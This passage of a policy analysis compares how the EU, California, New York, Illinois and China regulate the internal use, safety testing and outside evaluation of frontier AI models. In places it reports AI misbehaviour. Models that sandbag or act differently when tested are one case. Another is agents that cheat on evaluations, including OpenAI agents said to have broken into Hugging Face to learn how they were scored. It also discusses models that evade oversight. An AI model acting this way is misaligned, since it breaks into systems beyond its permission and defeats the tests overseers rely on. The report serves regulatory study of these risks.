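California's legislators avoided most of this argument by naming internal use in SB 53. A large developer's framework must describe how it assesses and manages "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models", including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The framework must also cover how the developer reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally", though the statute does not define "extensively".

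The developer must then send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and tells the office about in writing. They are exempt from California's public records law.

SB 53 requires a developer to summarise the assessments it makes, but does not specify how many it must make or what they must contain. A developer that made no assessments would have nothing to submit, although it would probably be violating its own framework. It is also unclear whether an evaluation like OpenAI's is a "use" of the model or a step in building it. But the reference to models that circumvent oversight suggests that the drafters had this sort of event in mind, and SB 53 has no research exclusion like the AI Act's for a company to rely on.

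The New York and Illinois laws cover both development and deployment. New York's act therefore applies to a model that engineers in a Manhattan office help train, even if no customer ever uses it. In Illinois, a large developer must have its disclosure statement on file before development as well as before release. Zhang points out that the transparency report, the central public disclosure, is still not required until deployment in Illinois, as in California. She expects Illinois to regulate what happens before deployment mainly through the annual audit.

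### A model that stays inside the company

As Pistillo points out, a developer may keep a model in-house for its entire lifetime. For example, a company in San Francisco could train a model with 3 x 10^26 operations, decide never to sell it, and use it for years to write product code and design the models it does sell. Engineers in its Dublin office could use it too.

If a developer in California never deploys a model, the developer's framework must still cover it, the state still receives summaries of its risks, and the developer must report any critical safety incident involving it. The developer does not have to publish a transparency report, so the public may not learn that the model exists. China's measures would not apply to a comparable model in Beijing, since they exempt organisations that develop and use generative AI without offering it to the public.

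Under recital 97 of the AI Act, the duties do not apply to a model used for "purely internal processes" if those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission's guidelines list the opposite case, a model "used in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service", as an example of placing on the market, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. The San Francisco company would have trouble denying that the model that writes its products' code is essential to them.

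Pistillo, a researcher at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, makes another argument. Putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". Under recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". A model that can write code and run experiments almost always works inside such a system. The company has therefore placed the model on the market by letting the Dublin engineers use it, even without selling it to anyone.

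One objection is that this relies heavily on a recital, which cannot override an article. Article 2 lists putting into service as a trigger for systems but not for models. Pistillo also considers reading "placing on the market" broadly enough to include a company's use of its own model, but concedes that this would remove most of the difference between that term and "putting into service". He argues that excluding models used internally would be perverse, because the Act would then apply to a company's weaker internal systems, built on narrow models, but not to the general-purpose models most likely to cause serious harm.

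The company might instead invoke Article 2(6), which exempts models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo reads this narrowly, because recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately. To distinguish the two, he draws on the EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions on less than one tonne of a substance a year, and product research as work on developing a product. By analogy, a small model that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour would be exempt, but a model that improves the training of commercial models would not.

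The analogy is imperfect because some plainly scientific projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are enormous, and a discovery about how models learn can end up in a product its discoverers never planned. But the San Francisco company uses its model for product code as well as research, so the model fails the "sole purpose" test wherever one draws the line between science and product development.

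Its better defence would be to withdraw the model from Dublin, so that there is no "own use in the Union". The Act also covers systems abroad when people use their output in the Union, so the Dublin engineers would have to stop using the model's code and research results too. The Commission could still argue that the model is essential to products on sale in Europe, and Pistillo notes that it is still unclear how regulators and courts will interpret "on the Union market".

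## What safety testing the laws require

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to test it. California, New York and Illinois instead require a large frontier developer to publish a plan for assessing catastrophic risk and to follow it, so a developer that skips a test breaks these state laws only if its plan included that test.

### The European duty to evaluate

Article 55(1)(a) of the Act requires the provider to "perform model evaluation in accordance with standardised protocols and tools" that reflect the state of the art. This includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model" to identify and mitigate systemic risks. Article 55(1)(b) requires the provider to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources", whether the risks come from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it.

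If a provider tested its model excellently, found that it could help a novice culture a dangerous pathogen, and released it unchanged, the provider would satisfy point (a) but breach point (b). Neither point specifies a particular test, a passing score or an unacceptable level of risk.

The detail is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the voluntary Code of Practice. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, which may explain why the chapter is so demanding.

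### From a list of risks to a decision

A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document on how it assesses and reduces systemic risk. In it, the company sets trigger points, such as an amount of training compute, at which it will run quick, often automated tests during development. The framework also includes an estimate of when the company's models will exceed the highest risk level any of them has reached. Signatories discussed these forecasts at their third taskforce meeting with the Commission, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

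At least once before release, the company must then carry out a full assessment, which begins with identifying risks. Four are compulsory for every model:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk:** the model makes it much easier to carry out an attack or cause an accident with such materials, or makes the result much worse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
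- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale, for instance by finding software flaws automatically.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

The company must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The chapter's examples include major accidents, damage to public mental health and concentration of power. Such a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale.

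For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could come about. The chapter lets the company decide how many to write and in how much detail, provided both are "appropriate". A biological scenario might involve a student with some laboratory training, an ordinary subscription to the model and three months to spare. The choice of scenario affects the later tests, because the testers have to be at least as good as the student at getting help from the model.

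The company then evaluates the model. It can use question sets, red-teaming, simulations or human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model. Some testing must be open-ended, so that testers can find abilities nobody thought to look for. The company uses the results and other evidence, such as past incidents and expert interviews, to estimate how probable and how severe the harm is. The estimate can be a probability distribution, but it can also be a single word such as "moderate", which leaves a lot of room for judgement.

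The company must then decide whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four compulsory risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin in case tests are weak, attackers get around safeguards, or the model improves after the assessment. The chapter specifies neither the tiers nor the size of the margin, so the company sets both and must justify its choices to the AI Office.

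Signatories promise to "only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if they judge its risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must add safeguards and assess the model again. Where necessary, they must also hold the model back, restrict access to it or withdraw it.

The company must keep monitoring the model after release, for example by collecting complaints, paying people who find flaws, or watching hacking forums for signs of misuse. It must also give some independent evaluators access to the model. If its reasons for judging the model safe no longer hold, it must repeat the full assessment. If it plans a change that would undermine those reasons, such as giving the model new tools, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the change.

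The chapter relaxes some of these requirements for a model no more capable or dangerous than a "safe reference model". For example, the company can skip outside evaluation. A model already on the market when the Commission published the chapter in July 2025 can serve as the reference without having gone through the full assessment, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The lighter requirements mostly help companies behind the frontier, since a model that sets new records will score higher than any reference.

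### Finding out what a model can do

A failed test does not prove that a model lacks an ability. A model that fails a hacking task after one plain request may succeed with a hundred attempts, a debugger and some extra training. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for bringing out a model's full ability. A model may also recognise a test and underperform on purpose, which is known as sandbagging.

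Under the Code, testers must use state-of-the-art methods to reduce both problems. They can give the model more computing time, better tools and better prompts, or fine-tune it for the task. At a minimum, they must match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model in the scenario and the conditions in which customers will use it. If customers will connect the model to a web browser and a code editor, a test without those tools is inadequate.

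The testing team also needs suitable access, including, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards. If a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, its safety training worked that time, but it may still know how. Testers must also check whether refusals or software bugs have lowered the scores. The chapter gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations, which is a long time for a company trying to release before a competitor.

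Companies must also test their safeguards, including against people trying to break them. In the Model Report, they compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model, so the AI Office can see how much the case for release depends on the safeguards. How far such tests can be trusted is a separate problem. The American state laws have no rules on elicitation.

### What counts as catastrophic in the state laws

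The three states' definitions of catastrophic risk are "virtually identical", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three definitions require a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or escaping control.

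The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, like the other two laws, excludes three things from the definition: lawful activity of the federal government, harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm, and information that people can already find in a similar form "from a source other than a foundation model".

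This definition is much narrower than the EU's list. Suppose a criminal uses a model to attack a bank's computers, approves each step and causes $2 billion in damage. The attack had meaningful human oversight and the model stayed under its user's control, so on a natural reading the risk of such an attack is not catastrophic under the American definition. The European Code clearly covers it as cyber offence. A chatbot that drove 60 people to suicide in separate conversations would also fall outside the American definition, because there was no single incident. A model that helped a campaign deceive millions of voters would fall outside it too, but signatories to the European Code have to assess that risk as harmful manipulation.

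The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion define how bad the outcome must be, but no statute specifies how likely it must be before the risk is "material".

### Turning a company's promise into a duty

Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework must cover ten topics, three of which concern testing most directly. The developer must describe:

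- how it defines and assesses thresholds for deciding whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk;
- how it applies mitigations, based on the results of those assessments; and
- how it reviews the assessments and mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company.

Other topics include the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models and the response to safety incidents. New York lists the same ten topics but requires the developer to describe them "in detail". The Illinois General Assembly adopted California's wording, with frameworks due from 2028.

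SB 53 makes a developer's testing commitments binding by requiring it to "comply with" its own framework. Suppose a company writes in its framework that it will not release a model above its biological threshold until a red team has spent two weeks trying and failing to break the safeguards. If this were only a policy on its website, the company could drop the two-week requirement as a launch date approached and risk only embarrassment. Under SB 53, releasing the model after one week is a violation. New York's act explicitly lists a developer's failure to comply with "its own frontier AI framework" among the grounds for a civil penalty.

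But the company decides what its framework promises. It could set its biological threshold at a model that designs, makes and releases a new pathogen without any human help. It might be years before any model reached that threshold, and until then the framework would require no biological safeguards, even for a model that guided a novice through each step.

The statutes put some limits on this. A framework has to consist of protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so a general statement of intent would probably not qualify. The developer must explain how it incorporates recognised standards and industry best practices, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. Outsiders can also read the threshold and criticise it. None of this lets the Attorney General reject a threshold simply for being too high. Legislators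 seem to have accepted this. *California SB 53* (2025) states in its findings that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

In all three states, a developer can also change its framework without anyone's permission. It must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of a material change, publish the new version and a justification. Revisions can be useful, since a threshold that seemed sensible may prove wrong once a better test exists. But a developer could also weaken its framework, release a model the next day and publish the explanation almost a month later.

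It is unclear from the law's text which version binds the company in the meantime. The Attorney General could argue that the duty to comply applies to the framework on the company's website, so Tuesday's release broke the law. The company would reply that the 30 days would then have little purpose. The Attorney General's reading seems better to me as policy, because otherwise a company could excuse any breach by saying it had already changed its mind.

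### Marginal-risk clauses

Some developers have written the exception into their frameworks from the start. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The reasoning behind this marginal-risk clause is that one more model with a dangerous capability adds little danger if that capability is already available elsewhere.

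This argument has some merit. If anyone can download a rival's model that gives detailed help with a weapon, strict filters on another model may inconvenience biologists without stopping an attacker. Similar reasoning appears in one place in the Code, which exempts a model from the security commitments if anyone can download the parameters of a more capable one.

But the second model may still add a good deal of risk. It may be easier to use, reach more people or give better answers. The company deciding whether the rival's model is unsafe has a commercial interest in the answer. And if several companies have such clauses, one careless release could lead each of them to relax its safeguards and cite the others as the reason.

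In California, a developer that invokes a marginal-risk clause is probably following its framework, because the clause is part of it. Invoking the clause also does not modify the framework, so the developer would not have to publish a justification within 30 days. The Attorney General would have to show that the clause's conditions were not met, or that the developer made misleading statements about them. Either would be hard to prove if the clause were vague.

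The statutory definition of catastrophic risk is inconsistent with part of the marginal-risk argument. It excludes risks from information that is already public, but only if the information is available from a source "other than a foundation model". The risk from a model repeating dangerous instructions therefore doesn't count if they are already in a textbook, but does count if only a rival's model provides them. In the second case, the developer must still treat the risk as catastrophic in its assessments and disclosures, though no provision stops it from accepting the risk.

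The Code is stricter, since a signatory may proceed only if the risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable. A rival's behaviour might affect the signatory's judgement of those risks, but the signatory must still make that judgement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office told signatories at the taskforce meeting of 17 July 2026 that a provider could invoke such a clause only in exceptional circumstances and under "appropriate evidentiary and procedural safeguards". CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) gives a similar account.

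So the AI Office did not rule out the clauses. Neither account explains what would count as exceptional or how much evidence a company would need. A sensible minimum would be to test the rival's model, show that it provides the dangerous capability, and send the results to the AI Office before relaxing anything.

### Whether a bad result can stop a release

None of the European or American laws sets a test that a model must pass before release. The laws differ in what happens if a company releases a model after a bad test result.

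| Law or code | Does a bad test result bar release? |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not expressly, but releasing the model without mitigating the risk breaches Article 55(1)(b) |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for signatories, until the risk is acceptable under the company's own criteria |
| California SB 53 | Only if the developer's framework says so |
| New York RAISE Act | Only if the developer's framework says so |
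| Illinois SB 315 | Only if the developer's framework says so, from 2028 |
| China, generative AI measures | Possibly, because some public services need a security assessment and registration |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | No, though the developer must reduce the risks it finds |

In the EU, the Commission can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but it does not approve models in advance, and the Code gives it little time to object. A signatory must give the AI Office its Model Report by the day of release. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it provides an interim version explaining why it judged the risks acceptable. The AI Office may read the detailed test results only after the model has reached millions of users.

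The outright bar in New York and Illinois applies to large developers that don't have a disclosure statement on file. New York's statement covers the company's name, offices, major owners and contact people. A developer could file the statement and release a model the same day, even if the model had failed every safety test.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 contained a stronger rule, which prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The 2026 amendment removed this prohibition. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, contained a similar one. Such a rule would have applied regardless of the company's own framework, so a company could not have used a weak threshold in its framework as a defence. The disadvantage is that developers could not have known beforehand what a court would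 consider unreasonable.

### One model on two routes

Suppose a large developer in San Francisco trains a model with 2 x 10^26 operations and plans to sell it in Europe and the United States. To measure biological risk, it asks two groups of novices to plan a hazardous laboratory procedure, one with the model and one with only a search engine. Its framework requires strong safeguards if the model raises the success rate by 20 percentage points or more. The safeguards must then bring the increase below 15 points, which leaves a safety margin of five. At 50 points, the company will not release the model at all. (The figures are hypothetical.)

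If the company has signed the Code, the European process begins during training. The company notifies the Commission, finalises its framework within four weeks and runs quick tests at each trigger point. It carries out the full assessment before release. In the first study, novices use the ordinary chatbot and the increase is 12 points. The company must test further, because the attacker in its scenario would do more than ask the chatbot questions. Its testers remove the model's refusals, add planning tools and fine-tune it, and the increase rises to 24 points.

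The model has crossed the 20-point threshold, so the company adds filters and repeats the study with skilled people trying to defeat them. The increase falls to 7 points. The company judges the risk acceptable, gives the AI Office its Model Report and releases the model. Two months later, someone publishes a way around the filters that brings the increase back up to 18 points. The company must repair the filters or restrict access, reassess the model and update its report.

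In California, the outcome depends on which tests the company committed to in its framework. If it committed only to a study of the ordinary chatbot, the 12-point result is below the threshold, and the company can publish a summary of the assessment and release the model without the filters. If it committed to full elicitation, it gets the 24-point result and has to add the filters, because releasing the model without them would violate its framework.

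The company could also raise its threshold from 20 points to 30. In California, it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. Under the Code, it would have to send the AI Office the new framework within five business days of approving it, and explain why a model that gives novices that much help still poses an acceptable risk.

A company that sells in both Europe and California may well write one framework for both. The Code's promise to proceed only when the risks are acceptable is voluntary in Europe, but California's Attorney General can enforce it if the company publishes it as part of its Californian framework.

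## Common standards for evaluation

In the hypothetical biology study above, the measured risk doubled when the testers prepared the model more thoroughly. If one company prepares its model less thoroughly than its rival does, a regulator cannot tell from their figures which model is more dangerous. A standardised evaluation would solve part of this problem. The law, or a standard the law relies on, fixes the test's questions, method or pass mark, so that two laboratories testing the same model would get comparable results.

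Article 55 of the EU AI Act calls for "standardised" protocols, but no official standard yet contains them. That leaves the article's other criterion, the "state of the art", which is open-ended. Its requirements rise as methods improve, without any change to the law, and a company may learn that its test fell short only when the Commission or a court judges it.

For high-risk systems, the Act refers instead to the "generally acknowledged state of the art", a phrase the European Commission repeated when it requested standards for those systems. A technique that one laboratory published last month may be state of the art but is unlikely to be generally acknowledged. Article 55 omits the words "generally acknowledged", so the Commission could argue that providers of the most capable models must keep up with the newest methods. A provider could reply that Article 55 also calls for "standardised"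 protocols, and that a month-old method is not one.

### Harmonised standards in the EU

A harmonised standard turns a law's general requirements into technical specifications. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* lists six steps for creating one, beginning with a formal request from the Commission. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, draft the text in a joint committee, JTC 21, put it out for comment, vote on it and publish it. The Commission then checks it against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard gets the presumption of conformity only after this citation.

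EN 18286 was the first harmonised standard to take effect under the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC adopted it in July 2026, and it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. It covers quality management at companies that provide high-risk systems, so it does not change how to evaluate a frontier model.

GPAI models could have harmonised standards too. Article 40 requires the Commission to request standards for all the high-risk requirements, but for the GPAI duties only "as applicable" (European Union, 2024; ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). The European Commission lists ten areas in which it has requested standards, from risk management to cybersecurity, and describes the current work as specific to high-risk systems. It does not appear to have requested a standard for evaluating GPAI models.

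This also rules out a fallback under Article 41, which lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies don't deliver. One condition, according to ai-act-law.eu, is that the Commission has already asked those bodies for a standard.

JTC 21 cannot take on more work quickly. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have the existing standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. The measures included a small drafting group to finish the six most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). In the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the Act, EU legislators cited the delays as one reason companies faced a heavier burden than expected.

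A standard for GPAI models would also be harder to write. The Carnegie Endowment argued in 2024 that precise standards are difficult for any technology as new and complex as AI, and treated general-purpose models as a separate problem. A standard for hiring software can be based on the software's purpose, but a GPAI model has no single purpose, and its developer may never have considered its dangerous uses.

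Who writes the standards is also disputed. The European Ombudsman records that a complainant questioned the Commission about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts on JTC 21. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). If JTC 21 ever takes on frontier models, their developers will have most of the relevant expertise and the most to gain from an easy test.

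Until common standards exist, the voluntary Code of Practice sets minimum conditions for testing and offers a choice of methods. It does not specify the test questions or the passing score, so two signatories can both follow it and still report results that are not comparable.

### Voluntary guidance in the United States

In California, New York and Illinois, a large developer's framework must address national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". None of the three statutes names a standard or requires a developer to adopt one. A company could probably comply by explaining that it had looked at the available guidance and found it unsuitable for measuring biological risk.

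A national standard is most likely to come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that specialises in measurement. In January 2026, CAISI released a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks, in which software gives a model a fixed set of questions or tasks and scores the answers. The guide covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes these practices as preliminary and voluntary, and says that CAISI expects to write more voluntary guidelines for other kinds of test.

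CAISI also tests some models itself before release. In May 2026, it signed agreements to do so with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing*. This testing depends on the companies' consent.

International guidance has not gone much further. In December 2025, CAISI hosted government institutes from several countries in San Diego, where they reached a preliminary consensus on automated evaluations, according to NIST. The institutes' network published a best-practice document, NAAIMES (2026), the following July. It does not cover red-teaming, interpreting results or the special difficulties of testing agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with tools. A regulator would want guidance on these subjects, because Article 55 requires adversarial testing and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging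 Face during a test of agents.

In California, a large developer that promised in its framework to follow NIST AI 800-2 would be bound by that promise. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs a stronger "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". This seems right, because developers can only promise to follow guidance that exists.

### China's pass marks

China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, set numerical requirements for testing in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document known as TC260-003. Its successor, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), contains the same figures. It took effect on 1 November 2025 as national standard GB/T 45654-2025.

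| Test | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of generated content | 2,000 questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% of answers free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |
| Training data, checked by people | None | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
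| Training data, checked by software | None | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

The provider writes the question banks and updates them at least once a month. The content bank must cover 31 risks, with at least 50 questions on each of 17 and at least 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so the provider can distribute the remaining 870 as it likes.

Suppose a company in Hangzhou tests a new chatbot. Reviewers find a listed risk in 83 of 1,000 answers, so 91.7% are acceptable and the chatbot passes the content test. It also refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse (96%), which is enough to pass the second test. The chatbot still fails the evaluation because it refuses 18 of the 300 questions it should answer (6%), three more than allowed.

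Under the 2025 standard's method, one such failure makes the whole "model output safety" item non-compliant. The limit on refusals stops a company from passing with a chatbot that avoids every sensitive subject. The chatbot should answer some questions on such subjects, including China's political system, history and national heroes.

The 90% mark is an average, so it can hide a serious weakness. If the bank has the minimum of 50 questions on promoting terrorism, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A model could answer all 25 unacceptably, answer everything else well, and still score 97.5%.

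### How a recommended standard gains force

The catalogue entry *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025) classes GB/T 45654-2025 as a recommended standard, so it does not bind anyone by itself. Its main requirements include the 90% mark, but the sample sizes and refusal rates are in an appendix labelled "for reference".

The recommended tests get their force from the security assessment and filing that China's binding Interim Measures of 2023 require for services that could sway public opinion. TC260-003 told companies to use its tests for this assessment and to submit the report when they file. If a company does the assessment itself, its legal representative and the people responsible for safety and for legal compliance must sign the report. The new standard likewise supports "filing and registration management". A company that ignores the recommended tests therefore has to persuade the authorities to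 accept different ones.

TC260 partly allowed for that. A company that used a different measure could explain it and prove that it was equally effective. A company that had tried and failed to meet a requirement had to describe its plan for meeting it later, and its report would conclude overall that it "partially" met the requirements. The Hangzhou company would have been in this position under the 2024 document. Neither document settles whether the authorities must then reject the filing. CSET, which translated both, considers it unclear how far China can enforce the stricter parts of the new standard while its AI companies compete so fiercely.

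These tests mainly concern prohibited content. The 31 risks include inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image, pornography, discrimination, copyright infringement and defamation. None of the prescribed tests measures whether a model can break into a computer network, escape its developer's control or help a novice make a pathogen. TC260-003 told providers to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, replicate itself, write malware or help create biological or chemical weapons, but it set no question bank or pass mark for these dangers. The main text of the 2025 standard omits the passage. Chinese developers therefore have less to do about frontier risks under these two documents than signatories have under the European Code.

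### How far to trust a score

A fixed test is attractive mainly because outsiders can compare the results. Anthropic could rank its three Claude Sonnet models because it measured them all on one index, but the index is internal, so nobody outside the company can score a rival's model on it.

Fixed tests are also easier to enforce. An official only has to count refusals to show that the Hangzhou chatbot failed. To show that a European provider's evaluation fell below the state of the art, the Commission would need expert evidence of good testing practice at the time, and the provider would bring its own experts.

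But a precise pass mark does not make the measurement precise. If a model gives acceptable answers 90% of the time, the standard error on a sample of 1,000 questions is

√(0.9 x 0.1 / 1,000) = 0.0095, or about one percentage point

A model with a true rate of 89% should fail, but it has roughly a one in six chance of scoring 90% or more on one such sample. A model with a true rate of 91% has about a one in eight chance of failing. These figures assume that the questions are drawn at random from everything users might ask, but questions in a bank written by the provider are not.

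CAISI's second report, NIST AI 800-3, deals with this problem. It distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on the wider range of questions they represent. The researchers tested 22 frontier language models on three popular benchmarks and used a statistical model that also estimates each question's difficulty. According to NIST, this method estimated the wider accuracy correctly and measured the uncertainty more efficiently than existing methods that don't use such a model. A legal standard could require developers to report uncertainty in this way without prescribing the benchmark questions.

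Fixed tests also go out of date, because once nearly every model passes, they no longer separate the safer models from the others. China's pass marks did not change between February 2024 and the 2025 standard, although the models improved greatly in that time. Monthly updates to the questions help only if the provider makes the new questions harder.

Training to the test is a more direct threat. The 2025 standard suggests that providers use a bank of risky questions to improve their models and then retest them. This is sensible engineering, but the standard doesn't require a different bank for the final assessment. A model trained on the assessment questions could score 99% and still fail when a user rephrases one. NIST's new evaluation programme, AITE, avoids this by keeping the test data hidden from the models beforehand, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program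 to Benchmark Performance*. The programme starts with models that handle both images and text.

Even when the questions are hidden, a model may recognise that it is taking a test and deliberately underperform, or behave better than usual. A fixed format probably makes a test easier to recognise. Models can also cheat on tests of agents, as CAISI staff described in a write-up listed on NIST's *CAISI Research Blog*. The Hugging Face break-in was an extreme case. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August 2026 that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined the attack, and that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

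The objections are strongest against fixed questions and pass marks, and much weaker against a fixed procedure, such as a minimum number of attempts per task, a required level of access and a common way of reporting uncertainty. A European standard for procedure would let the AI Office compare two companies' results even if the testers kept changing the questions. Someone would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

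## Outside evaluators and auditors

A company that follows a good test procedure may still interpret the results generously, because it wants to release the model. Outsiders can check its work in two ways. An evaluator tests the model, for instance by trying to make it give instructions for a weapon. An auditor checks whether the company did what the law and its own framework require, for instance by comparing the date a red team finished with the date of release. A developer that met those requirements can pass an audit even if its model did badly in an evaluation.

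The EU's Code of Practice commits its signatories to using evaluators. Illinois will require auditors.

### When the Code requires an outside evaluation

Article 55 of the AI Act requires a provider to evaluate its model but does not say who must do the testing. Appendix 3.5 of the Code, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, requires independent external evaluators, as well as the company's own staff, to test the model. This applies to each systemic risk separately, so a company that has an outside test of hacking ability still needs one for biological weapons.

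A signatory can skip the outside evaluation in two cases. One is the exemption for a model no more dangerous than a safe reference model. It applies only if the company foresees no materially different way for the harm to occur, the new model scores no higher on quick benchmarks, and no known difference between the models points to a material increase in risk. The company makes this comparison itself and justifies it in its Model Report. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

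In the other case, the company looks for a qualified evaluator but fails to appoint one. It must search early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It can then release the model without an outside evaluation, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The Code doesn't specify how much this uncertainty should affect the decision.

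The search for outside evaluators has to start well before release. A 20-business-day public call followed by a 20-business-day evaluation takes eight weeks, not including time to negotiate a contract or fix any problems the evaluators find.

Evaluators need significant expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and proper information security. They must also be independent, which the Code defines as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. Payment alone presumably doesn't count as dependence, because then only volunteers and government institutes would qualify. But the Code gives no figure for how much income from one company is too much. A non-profit that got 70% of its income from OpenAI, for example, would probably fail the definition when testing an OpenAI model but might pass when testing a Google model.

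In June 2026, the AI Office was still developing requirements for the independence and qualifications of external evaluators. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts that month to an online workshop on the subject, tentatively set for 15 July.

### How much evaluators get to see

Outside evaluators, like the company's own testers, should get adequate access, information, time and resources under Appendix 3.4. Besides the model version with the fewest safeguards, access can include the model's written reasoning and its activations (the numbers passing through the model as it works). Where appropriate, evaluators should also get the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), relevant training data and earlier test results. They also need engineering support and enough computing power to repeat their tests. The company may not store or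 analyse outside evaluators' questions and the model's answers without the evaluators' permission.

Words such as "adequate" and "as appropriate" leave a company a lot of discretion. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels, each adding to the one before, and matches each to a standard in the Code's definition of "appropriate".

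| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Asking questions and reading answers, including from versions without safeguards | System prompt, topics in the training data, brief statements about internal results | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning, and the probability the model gives to each possible next token | Detailed test methods, settings used in the product | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
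| AL3 | Full access to the model's internal workings | Full internal test reports, detailed make-up of the training data | More than 20 business days | More innovative than the state of the art |

Deeper levels of access can reveal what questioning a model alone would miss. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator with AL1 access needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An evaluator with AL2 access can calculate the probability of that answer from the model's output probabilities. AL3 access may help show that a model is underperforming on purpose.

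Deeper access also creates risks. Outsiders can use token probabilities to work out parts of a model's design, and an evaluator who works for several companies may carry one company's secrets to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can mostly control these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, having evaluators work on site, and using confidentiality agreements.

Evaluators have had much less time than the Code suggests. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For Sonnet 4.5, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week. Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given evaluators more than 20 business days, and no case of outside evaluators getting AL3 access to a closed model. When METR tested an OpenAI model, OpenAI did not share its internal results but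 attested that METR's findings did not contradict them.

Some evaluators have had better access to the model. OpenAI has let outsiders fine-tune models and see token probabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic have given British and American government testers several versions of their safeguards to attack.

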